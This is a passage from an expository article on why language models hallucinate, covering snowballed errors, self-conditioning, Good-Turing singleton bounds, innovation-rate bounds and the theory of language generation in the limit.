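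The study explains the drop with a statistical model in which an error at one position makes errors at other positions more likely. This statistical model is motivated by the way language models relate each token to earlier ones, but it isn't derived from their architecture. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, likewise argues on theoretical grounds that reliability declines at a rate that depends on how the output's tokens are correlated.

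Exposure bias is an older explanation for why one error leads to more. During pretraining, the context is always text from the training data. During generation, the context increasingly consists of the model's own output, including mistakes that it has had little training in continuing from. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors accumulated with length in the language models of the time, and that perplexity largely missed this because it reflects the average error per step.

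The forum post quotes an example in which ChatGPT, asked to play and comment on a chess game, writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. ChatGPT then plays its later moves as if the queen were gone.

### Defending a wrong answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested how often a model invents support for its own mistake. They asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. When they asked in a separate session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said it wasn't.

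The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. Each question in the first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the right answer was always yes. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. Those in the third listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveler could get from one given city to another. The right answer was always no for the second and third sets. To support a wrong answer, a model would need to make a specific false claim about a factor, a senator or a flight, and the researchers could then ask the same model about that claim in a new session.

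ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 60% of the questions wrong on average, and GPT-4 answered 83% wrong. When asked about their own false claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call these rejected claims snowballed hallucinations, because the model made them after giving a wrong answer but rejected them when that answer was absent.

Their explanation starts with the first word, which was "Yes" or "No" in about 96% of GPT-4's answers and about 98% of ChatGPT's. Neither model could work through a factorisation or a chain of flights in the single computation that produces one token, so the first word was close to a guess. After the wrong answer "No, 9677 is not a prime number", a human writer would normally give a factorisation, so a model trained on human text assigns one a high probability. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes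 the effect as a false premise that strengthens the association with a false continuation.

The error rates don't measure general accuracy. All the right answers within a set were the same, so a model that tended toward the wrong answer when it had to answer at once would fail nearly the whole set. The separate checks have a similar weakness. The right reply to the decisive question was always "no", so a model that said "no" too readily would appear to catch its own mistakes. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because ChatGPT rejected 97% of its false flights but only 37% of its false factors. Still, a comparison set of true claims would have made the result stronger.

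Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and reduced the error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. In 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, the model again made a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. A mistake in an early step of the reasoning can lead to further false claims, just as a mistaken "No" can.

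### When a record of mistakes produces more

In snowballing, a model makes further mistakes that support one earlier false claim. Sinha and colleagues found more generally that earlier errors made a model worse at a task even when there was no false claim to support.

In one experiment, models received a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model was given one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first turn almost perfectly. Yet within 15 turns the best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

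To count only new mistakes, the researchers also checked whether each total followed correctly from the model's previous total, right or wrong. Accuracy by this measure also fell as the task went on. The fall might have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers wrote made-up conversation histories with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100.

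Both causes lowered accuracy. At turn 100 it was lower than at the start even when every earlier total was right, and it dropped further as the share of wrong totals rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but still got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model continues the pattern in its context, so a conversation full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

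Reasoning before answering changed this, but only in models trained for it. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before each answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Ordinary models told to think step by step still got worse. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task over a likely continuation, and their setup deleted the earlier reasoning from the conversation. The thinking models also didn't refer back to their previous totals in their reasoning, which helps when the totals are wrong but might not in a task where earlier results matter more.

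Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to recheck the earlier total at every turn gave mixed results, and some models made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Removing older turns from the context helped considerably, but this is only possible when those turns are no longer needed.

In another test, the models had to add many numbers in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at as few as four additions. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would be about one uncorrected error in 10,000 additions. DeepSeek-R1 still writes one token at a time, so its gain over DeepSeek-V3 didn't require the redesign LeCun calls for.

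Adding up numbers is an artificial task, and a wrong total isn't a false claim about the world. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed other researchers' records of failed AI agent runs and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They admit such judgements are subjective.

### From a rare draw to a false passage

Neither experiment tracks the effects of a wrong token drawn by chance. Zhang and colleagues had the models always take the most likely token, so the wrong "No" did not come from random sampling. When they sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which is close to the model's own distribution, GPT-4 still got 82% of the questions wrong. In the other experiment, the researchers supplied the wrong totals in the false histories.

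The results are still relevant to rare draws, because the context contains the tokens but not their probabilities. If a model gives "No" a probability of one in a thousand and the program happens to draw it, the model's distribution for the next token is the same as if "No" had been the most likely token.

The effect of a wrong word depends on how much of the later text builds on it. An odd adjective in a description of a house is likely to stay an isolated error, since little that follows depends on it. A senseless word, such as "cheese" in place of a month, may disrupt the rest of the sentence, but a reader will notice. A wrong word is more dangerous when it is plausible and settles something the text must then explain, such as a yes, a name or a date. Many fluent continuations are then possible, most of them false. Unless the model corrects itself through further reasoning or something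 outside it checks the claim, it will probably write a false continuation in the same confident wording as a true account.

When one wrong word leads to further errors, the number of false statements rises but the number of bad answers does not. If the wrong "No" has a probability of one in a thousand and a false explanation always follows, one answer in a thousand contains the false passage, whether that passage has two false statements or ten. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 100 false statements. If the statements were scattered independently, they would affect about 95 answers. If they came in groups of five, they would affect only 20. A formula that treats errors as independent would therefore overestimate the number of bad answers and underestimate how many false statements each one contains.

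Repeating the question in a new session removes the wrong word from the context. If that word had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled, the second answer will almost certainly contradict the first. This check would have worked poorly for GPT-4 on the prime number questions, because about three in four sampled answers were wrong.

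## Why facts seen only once lead to false answers

A model whose training text never gives a person's birthday has no basis for picking the right date out of 365. How often this happens depends on how much the training text leaves out. The text doesn't show which facts are missing, but counting the facts that appear in it only once gives an estimate of how often the missing ones will come up.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

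Suppose someone collects ten mentions of birthdays from newspapers. Three are about Ada, two about Ben, two about Carla, and one each about Dev, Eva and Finn. The chance that the next mention will be about somebody new is the missing mass. Its Good-Turing estimate is the number of people who appear exactly once, divided by the number of mentions:

3 ÷ 10 = 30%

Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. To see why it works, suppose we hide one of the ten mentions at random. The person in it is missing from the other nine only if that person is Dev, Eva or Finn, which has a 3 in 10 chance. All ten mentions came from the same source, so the hidden one is just like a new one. The chance that a new mention is about someone absent from a sample of nine is therefore also about 30%. This chance is slightly lower for a sample of ten, but the difference vanishes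 as samples grow.

The estimate is the number of people who appear exactly once divided by the total number of mentions. In the sample, three of the six people appear once and there are ten mentions, so the estimate is 30%. Dividing by the number of people instead would give 50%. This mistake is easy to make because researchers often loosely describe the singleton rate as the share of facts that appear exactly once.

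Ten mentions are far too few for a reliable estimate. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (Nature, 2026), gives an error bound for any source with independent draws. By its formula, with 95% probability, an estimate from 10,000 mentions is within about 5 percentage points of the missing mass, and one from a million is within about half a point.

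### From missing facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) turns this estimate into a lower limit on how often a model makes false statements. The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. One of the paper's examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. An inequality such as 572 < 120,523 isn't arbitrary, because it follows a rule that a model can learn.

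The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each training document contains at most one arbitrary statement, and all the statements in the training data are true.
- The documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, and the model writes without a prompt.
- True statements are sparse, meaning that equally plausible false ones vastly outnumber them.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and each can be expected to make up the same share of future text.

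The assumption of error-free data is unrealistic, but mistakes in the training text should only add to the models' false statements. The result could fail for a real kind of fact if the assumptions about sparsity or unseen statements don't hold for it.

The theorem also depends on a definition of calibration, which here compares the model's probabilities with what people write, not with how often an answer is right. A model is calibrated in this sense if a statement it produces with probability z makes up, on average, a share z of the statements in human text. This is the probability of the whole statement, in any wording. Kalai and Vempala point out that old models which predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated word by word, and hallucination was hardly a problem for them because they mostly wrote gibberish.

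Suppose the singleton rate is 30%, so that about 30% of new human text states facts absent from the training data. A model that gave every unseen statement a probability of zero would be badly calibrated. To be calibrated, it has to give unseen statements a total probability of about 30%. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so close to 30% of its output will be false.

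Written out, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − γ,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3r ÷ γ − √(6 × ln(6 ÷ γ) ÷ n)

where n is the number of training documents and r is the ratio of true statements to false ones. To measure miscalibration, one groups statements by the probability the model gives them, compares each probability with its group's average share of real text, and takes half the sum of the differences.

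At 99% certainty, γ is 0.01, so the last term is about 0.6 percentage points for a million documents and the term with r is 300 × r. The term with r is negligible for statements about people's lunches, because there are almost endless false combinations of person, food, place and day. But each birthday has only 364 wrong dates, and 300 ÷ 364 is 82%, so the theorem gives no useful limit for birthdays at that level of certainty. Birthdays also break the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Once a text has given Ada's birthday, the other 364 dates are certainly false for her, while every date is still possible for someone whose birthday has not appeared. Kalai and Vempala allow a weaker version of this assumption, but it makes the term with r even larger.

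### Turning a generator into a judge

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues found a more general argument that also covers prompts and answers such as "I don't know". It compares producing valid text with the seemingly easier task of recognising it.

A finite set of plausible texts is divided into a set V of |V| valid texts and a set E of |E| errors. The training distribution contains no errors and gives each text x probability p(x), while the model produces x with probability q(x). The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.

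Next, imagine a test made up of texts, each with the question "Is this valid?" Half of the texts come from the training distribution, so they are valid. The other half are errors, with every error in E equally likely to come up. To answer, one looks up the probability the model gives the text. If q(x) is greater than 1 ÷ |E|, the answer is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". The share of wrong answers on this test is err_iiv, short for the error rate on the question "is it valid?". The result is that

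err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. If A is the set of texts the model gives more than 1 ÷ |E|, then

δ = |q(A) − p(A)|

An auditor could estimate it by comparing how many texts are above the threshold in a sample of training text and in a sample of the model's output.

The proof starts from the judge's two possible mistakes, accepting an error and rejecting a valid text. Any particular error comes up in the test with probability 1 ÷ (2|E|). The judge accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, which is more than twice its probability in the test. The errors that the judge accepts therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

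Let m be the share of training text that the judge rejects. Since valid texts are half of the test, this adds m ÷ 2 to err_iiv. By the definition of δ, the model must give texts at or below the threshold a total probability of at least m − δ. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1 ÷ |E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V| ÷ |E|. The rest are errors, which add at least m − δ − |V| ÷ |E| to err. Adding the two parts gives the formula.

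A single birthday shows how it works. Suppose the only plausible texts are the 365 possible statements of one woman's birthday, so that |V| is 1, |E| is 364, and the threshold is 1/364. Here are three models:

| What the model does | err_iiv | δ | Lower limit on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every date the same probability | 50% | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the right date | 0 | 0 | below 0 | 0 |
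| Always gives the same wrong date | 50.1% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The model that spreads its guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold, so the judge rejects every date, including the correct one. The formula's result is then within a thousandth of a percentage point of the actual error rate. For the model that always gives the same wrong date, the formula guarantees no minimum error rate, because the model is miscalibrated, even though all its answers are wrong. A model can be miscalibrated because it declines to answer when it hasn't learned the fact, or because it gives a false answer with certainty, and δ doesn't distinguish between these cases.

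### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Kalai and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy loss itself pushes δ towards zero. Suppose one multiplied the probability of every text in A by some number s and then rescaled all the probabilities so that they added up to 1 again. The part of the average loss that depends on s is

−p(A) × log(s) + log(1 − q(A) + s × q(A))

At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of this expression is q(A) − p(A), and its size is δ. If δ isn't zero, raising or lowering s a little would reduce the loss, so training hasn't reached a minimum.

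For example, suppose the model gives the texts in A a total probability of 60%, but they make up only 50% of human text. Setting s to 2/3 brings the model's total down to 50% and lowers the loss by about 0.02 per text. This improvement requires no new facts, only a slightly lower probability for each text in A.

The argument assumes that the network can make such an adjustment and that training produces it. It also concerns the average loss on new text from the same source. Training a model on the same text many times can keep lowering the loss on that text while the model's calibration on new text gets worse.

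The usual evidence that base models are calibrated is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. After reinforcement learning, they matched less well. Kalai and Vempala caution that their theorem is about a different kind of calibration from the one measured on multiple-choice questions. Calibration is very hard to measure in free text because each fact can be worded in so many ways.

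### The bound for facts without a pattern

To get a figure for birthdays, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and one fixed way to write it. Each training example contains either the right answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N.

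If the training data never answer a question, nothing in them depends on what its answer is. One could even imagine choosing the right date after training had finished. The judge is then no better than a coin toss on that question, and its error rate over all questions is at least about half the missing mass. The factor of 2 in the formula cancels the half, and the Good-Turing estimate replaces the missing mass with the singleton rate. With at least 99% probability,

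err ≥ sr − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 × ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

If the singleton rate is 20% and there are 364 wrong dates, the term 2 ÷ 364 is about 0.5 percentage points. With a million training examples, the next term is 117.9 ÷ 1,000, or 11.8 points, so the error rate is at least 7.7% minus δ. With a hundred million, that term falls to 1.5 points and the lower bound rises to 18% minus δ. Below about 325,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The formula counts only examples of the relevant kind, such as statements of birthdays, not all the tokens in the training text.

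The limit can't be much higher than this. The supplement to the Nature paper describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the training data. When the data don't contain an answer, the model outputs "I don't know" as often as human text would and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random. With a hundred million examples and the same singleton rate, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

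Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The two figures need not refer to the same facts. The theorem uses the facts seen once to estimate how many facts the training data leaves out, and a model may or may not remember the ones it saw. A model that has memorised every fact seen once gets all of those right, and its errors are about people whose birthdays the training data never gave.

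Adding "I don't know" to the training text would make a calibrated model say it more often, but only as often as it appears in the text. Suppose that in text about people who weren't in the model's training data, half of the answers to a birthday question are "I don't know" and the other half are the right date. The model will then say "I don't know" half the time and make up a date the other half. Such admissions are uncommon in ordinary text, since a writer who doesn't know someone's birthday usually doesn't mention it.

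The 20% figure is an illustration, not a measurement. Kalai and Vempala suggest that public meeting notes and similar posts are full of unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else, and that developers make singletons more common when they remove duplicates from the training text. They imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches might be singletons. Getting a better figure would require counting facts, not words, in a real training corpus.

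The bound applies to base models, so whether post-training can avoid these errors is a separate question. It also assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text answers them. The error rate will be lower than the formula predicts for users who ask mostly about famous people, and higher for those who ask about their neighbours.

### Capitals, references and letters

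There are only about 200 countries, and most of their capitals appear many times in the training text. The singleton rate for capitals is therefore zero or close to it, and the right-hand side of the formula is negative. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get capitals wrong, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this. A model can still give some probability to a wrong capital for reasons other than a shortage of data, as GPT-2 did for Ghana.

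Kalai and Vempala showed that their theorem applies separately to each kind of fact. For the same model, it predicts many errors about the birthdays of private individuals but doesn't require any about capital cities.

Invented references don't fit this pattern. Authors, publishers and indexes all list the same articles and books, so few references should be singletons. Yet false references are among the best-known hallucinations, and both papers say that the singleton bound doesn't explain them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, in that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training data would. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as a possible cause, since a network has to store much besides titles.

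The general formula also covers poor models, since it applies whatever the reason the judge fails. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that sees only the previous two words and must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Because it sees only "out of" in both cases, its error rate can't fall below one half, however much text it was trained on. They give a similar explanation for DeepSeek-V3's trouble counting letters in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its reasoning and counted correctly.

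### Tests with controlled training data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by varying how often facts were repeated in the training data. They call the singleton rate the monofact rate. Their first models were very simple and predicted each item from the one before it. The facts were rows from a film database, each with an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained each model on 10,000 rows and then had it generate 10,000. A row that credited *Dune: Part Two* to Christopher Nolan, for instance, would count as a hallucination.

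As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. For perfectly calibrated models, the theorem's lower limit would rise to 100%, so these results can fit the theorem only if the models were badly miscalibrated at high singleton rates. Miao and Kearns report that miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate. The experiment supports the direction of the effect much better than its size, and they note that the exact coefficients varied a great deal with the model and the data.

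The training sets also differed in how many distinct facts they contained. A set of 10,000 rows that are all singletons contains 10,000 different facts, while a set of the same size with no singletons contains at most 5,000. A model trained on fewer facts has fewer pieces to recombine wrongly, so some of the improvement may come from the smaller variety and not from the missing mass.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples. In the simple models, duplicating about 6% of the rows halved the hallucination rate in some cases. They then fine-tuned four small language models on made-up biographies. With T5-small, an older Google model, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training, and hallucinations fell by roughly 40%.

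However, the repetition halted a slow improvement in accuracy on direct questions. The reduction in hallucinations also depended on the type of model. In two versions of GPT-2, whose architecture is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucinations more common, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10%. The GPT-2 results fit the example of the model that always gives the same wrong date, where miscalibration lowered the theoretical minimum error rate but not the actual one. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may become prone to bringing up the repeated facts.

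Several studies have found that large models trained on real text recall facts much less accurately when those facts seldom appear in the pretraining data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) cites a number of them, including *Large language models struggle to learn long-tail knowledge* (Kandpal and others, 2023). Later work found that larger models still had the gap. The theorem would allow a model to remember perfectly everything it had read even once, but real models forget or never properly learn some facts in their training text, so their error rate on rare facts can be well above the singleton rate.

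Uzunoglu and colleagues asked whether the missing mass could be useful, since an unseen statement can be a discovery as well as a falsehood. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, discoveries are practically impossible, because every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and hardly any are. But in science, known results make some unseen statements much more plausible than others. If the unseen statements a model produces have, on average, a one-in-two chance of being true, it will make one discovery for each falsehood. If the chance is one in ten, it will make one discovery for every nine falsehoods.

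They tested this on two tasks. In one, a model had to name the exact formula of a material from its chemical elements, some of its properties and a description of its structure with the atoms' identities removed. The training materials came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 copy. In the other task, the model had to find the single change to a stretch of DNA that would alter its activity in a specified way. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on training sets of equal size in which the share of singletons ranged from 0 to 100%. In the materials task, a singleton was a combination of elements that appeared only once, which is a looser criterion than a fact that appears only once.

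More singletons led to more exact matches in both tasks and with both models. For example, with 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula for 21.3% of the test materials when its training data had no singletons and 27.8% when it had only singletons. The effect remained when the researchers kept the number of different element combinations fixed, so variety alone doesn't explain it.

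On unseen materials from the same 2024 copy as the training data, a higher singleton rate increased both right and wrong new formulas, as the theory predicts. On the newer test materials, 98 to 99% of the output was new at every singleton rate, and a higher rate shifted it from wrong formulas towards right ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two sets, since a singleton rate only estimates what is missing from the sample's source. This limit also matters for chatbots, because their users' questions come from a different source than their training text.

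Training on the same data for three or five rounds instead of one made calibration worse where singletons were common, and the link between singletons and correct new formulas disappeared. This is some evidence that calibration matters in practice, not only in the proof. The researchers counted a formula as correct only if it exactly matched the recorded one, so some formulas they counted as hallucinations may describe materials that would work.

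### A false answer can be as likely as the true one

The errors that the bound describes can occur without sampling from the low-probability tail. In the supplement's memorising model, a stranger's true birthday has exactly the same probability as each of the 364 false ones, so no probability cut-off could separate it from them.

When a model has to guess, each false answer is more likely if there are fewer possible answers. A model guessing a stranger's birth month gives each wrong month a probability of about 8%. If it has to guess which of two brothers is older because the training text doesn't include the answer, the false answer has a probability of one half.

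Even the most likely answer can be false. Suppose that 70% of the people with a certain surname are French and 30% are Belgian, and that a model is asked the nationality of one of them who never appears in its training text. A calibrated model gives "French" a probability of 70% and "Belgian" 30%, so its most likely answer is false if the person is Belgian. Sampling from this distribution gives the wrong nationality for 42% of such people. Always choosing the most likely answer reduces that to 30%, but the model is then wrong about all the Belgians.

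## Whether every text generator must produce falsehoods

The bound for facts seen only once guarantees errors in calibrated models, but a text generator doesn't have to be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers questions that are in the database, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, and works out sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates as long as the database is right.

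The formula does not force this system to make errors, because the system is badly calibrated. Suppose that human text always answers birthday questions with the right date, and that 30% of the questions are about people the database leaves out. The system assigns zero probability to those people's true dates, so the judge built from it rejects 30% of the valid texts and err_iiv is 15%. All of the system's replies are above the judge's threshold, but only 70% of human replies are, so δ is 30%. The lower limit on the error rate is then 2 × 15% − 30% minus a small term, which is below zero.

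Kalai and colleagues cite an article in *Nature*, another in *Scientific American* and a research paper as examples of the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A lookup table of correct answers that abstains on every other question never hallucinates, which is enough to refute the claim in its general form. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which pretraining tends to calibrate. However, a lookup table can't write a letter or summarise a report, and this example doesn't show whether training can get a chatbot to abstain as reliably.

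### Statements outside the training data

A model can give up calibration and still make errors, like the model that always gives the same wrong birthday. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, looked for a simpler property that makes hallucination unavoidable. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they call the total probability of those statements the innovation rate.

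They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are sparse and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They drop the assumption that every unseen statement has the same expected share of future text.

Every model that hallucinates also innovates, because the training data contain only true statements and any false one must come from outside them. To show that the reverse is nearly always true, let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen ones. If each unseen statement has the same chance q of being true, the expected number of true unseen statements is U × q. This can't exceed K, so q is at most K ÷ U. Now take any unseen statement to which the model gives some probability. It is false with probability at least

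1 − K ÷ U

and if unseen statements outnumber true ones by a billion to one, that is close to certainty. Calibration plays no part in the argument. It matters only because a calibrated model has to innovate whenever the training data leave something out.

The probability in this result describes our uncertainty about which statements are true, not how often the model errs. A model that "hallucinates with high probability" in this sense almost certainly gives some false statement a probability above zero, but that probability could be negligible. Every model that samples from an unaltered softmax innovates, so the result adds little to what the outlier argument already shows about whether errors exist.

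Das and Srivastava also have a bound on the rate. With probability at least 1 − γ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K ÷ (γ × U))

If U is a billion times K and γ is 1%, the factor in brackets is 0.9999999, so a model that gives 20% of its probability to unseen statements has a hallucination rate of almost exactly 20%. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound has an error term that grows with the number of training documents. With a billion documents, that term would be about 100, and since no rate can exceed 1, the bound would guarantee nothing. The size of the training set affects Das and Srivastava's bound only if it changes how much probability the model gives to unseen statements.

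A second bound holds with probability 1 − K ÷ U, and its proof shows why a model cannot avoid the problem by allocating probability differently. If the model spreads its probability thinly over unseen statements, nearly all of it goes to false ones, because at most K are true. If it concentrates its probability on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false, because nothing indicates which ones are true. This bound holds with higher probability than the first but is much weaker. It guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least 1 ÷ (K + 1) of the innovation rate, or about a millionth when there are a million true statements.

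The link between missing mass and innovation is just as weak. A calibrated model's innovation rate is at least the missing mass divided by K + 1. If the missing mass is 30% and K is a million, this guarantees an innovation rate of at least about 0.00003%. A useful figure for the hallucination rate requires measuring innovation directly, which a developer with the training data can do.

Das and Srivastava tested this with very simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews and measured the innovation rate, the share of generated texts that were absent from the training data. A person and four language models then judged whether each text could be a review. The share that failed closely tracked the innovation rate.

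This is weak evidence about falsehoods, since the judges assessed whether a text read like a review, not whether it was true. A model that uses more of the preceding words also copies more and writes more coherently, so the innovation and hallucination rates would fall together in any case. In a second experiment, where the possible errors were combinations of names, birthplaces and employers that looked made up, the two rates were identical. Das and Srivastava expected this because the records had so little structure, and they say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models.

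### When an unseen statement is likely to be true

The sum 48,213 + 7,090 = 55,303 may well appear nowhere in a model's training text, but a calculator gets it right. So the abstaining system of Kalai and colleagues innovates whenever someone asks it for a new sum, yet never hallucinates. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is false for arithmetic, because anyone who knows the rule for addition can tell true sums from false ones.

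The same happens whenever one statement follows from another. If the training text includes the fact that Ada is Ben's mother, then "Ben is Ada's son or daughter" is true even if no one has written it down.

Any application of the innovation result needs restrictions like those of Kalai and Vempala, who count statements instead of wordings and limit their theorem to arbitrary facts. Without such restrictions, the assumption would apply to the exact wording of everything a chatbot writes. Most sentences longer than a few words are new, so the innovation rate would be close to 100%, and the result would imply that almost everything the chatbot wrote was false, which contradicts users' experience.

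Das and Srivastava, like Kalai and Vempala, also consider a looser assumption, under which an unseen statement can be up to c times as likely to be true as the average one. The chance that an innovating model hallucinates is then at least 1 − c × K ÷ U. If the average unseen statement has a one-in-a-million chance of being true and some unseen sum is certainly true, c must be at least a million. But then c × K ÷ U is at least 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination. The bound can therefore still be useful when there are weak hints about which unseen statements are true, but not when a rule determines which are true.

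Another problem is that this framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training data could produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination. This hardly matters for birthdays, but it matters a great deal for scientific discoveries.

### Learning to produce only valid text

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied what a program can achieve when the valid texts do have a pattern. They describe a game between a program and an opponent who both have the same list of candidate languages. A "language" here is any infinite set of texts, and one can think of each as the set of true statements in one possible world. The list may be infinite, but it must be countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

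The opponent secretly picks a language and reveals its texts one at a time, in any order, and every text must eventually appear. After each one, the program must output a text it hasn't seen. Nobody tells it whether its output is valid. The program succeeds if all its outputs are valid from some step onward. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single method succeeds for every countable list of languages.

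For example, suppose each language is a sequence of whole numbers that goes up forever in equal steps. The opponent reveals 5 and 12. The step must divide 7, so it is either 1 or 7, and in both cases 19, 26 and 33 belong to the sequence. The program can keep adding 7 to produce valid numbers without knowing the step or where the sequence starts.

Naming the language is much harder. Suppose the list also includes sequences that extend in both directions. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the program guesses "all integers from 0 up", then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the program guesses "all integers from −1 up", and repeats this with −2, −3 and so on. If the program ever fails to make the next guess, the opponent keeps counting upwards forever, and that guess would have been correct. If the program always makes the next guess, the opponent eventually reveals every integer,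 and the program has guessed wrong infinitely often. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identifying a language from valid examples is impossible in general, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when it is possible.

A program can also succeed when no output is guaranteed to be valid. Suppose each language consists of an upward sequence of evenly spaced numbers plus any finite set of stray numbers. Every number revealed so far might be a stray, so no new number is certain to be valid. The program can still add the difference between the two largest revealed numbers to the larger one, so that after 5, 12 and 40 it outputs 68. This rule is always right once two numbers larger than every stray have been revealed, although the program can never confirm that this has happened.

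In the general case, after t examples the program considers the first t candidates on the list and discards those that are missing at least one example. It then selects each remaining candidate that fits entirely inside every earlier remaining one, and outputs a new text from the last candidate selected. Any candidate listed before the true language that doesn't contain all of it lacks some valid text, and the program discards that candidate when the text appears as an example. Once all such candidates are gone, the true language fits inside every earlier remaining candidate, so the program selects it too. Any candidate selected after it on the list must fit inside the true language, so the program's output is valid from then on.

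This is a strong result against the claim that generating new text must lead to errors, but it doesn't limit how many errors the program makes before the errors stop. If the language comes from a finite list, a fixed number of examples is enough to avoid further errors, but only if the program can choose what to write about. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show how a prompt changes this with an example of two languages. Every text that starts with "a" is valid in both, but texts that start with "b" must have an odd length in one language and an even length in the other. A program that has seen only texts starting with "a", even a million of them, has to guess which lengths are valid when it must continue from "b".

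A model asked for a stranger's birthday is in the same position as the program in the game, except that the model can reply "I don't know."

The requirement that the list be countable also excludes purely arbitrary facts. If there are infinitely many people and any combination of birthdays is possible, the set of combinations is uncountable. For any program that guesses by a fixed rule, there would be some combination on which it keeps guessing wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the bounds on birthday errors, because it applies to worlds in which the program can eventually infer enough from the examples about what it hasn't seen.

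### Validity and breadth

In the general method, the program may have to keep moving to smaller languages that fit inside the true one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early phase, when it selects languages that are too large, to hallucination. They compare its later phase, when it draws its outputs from an ever smaller part of the true language, to mode collapse, the tendency of some generative models to produce only a few kinds of output. They left open whether a program could avoid both.

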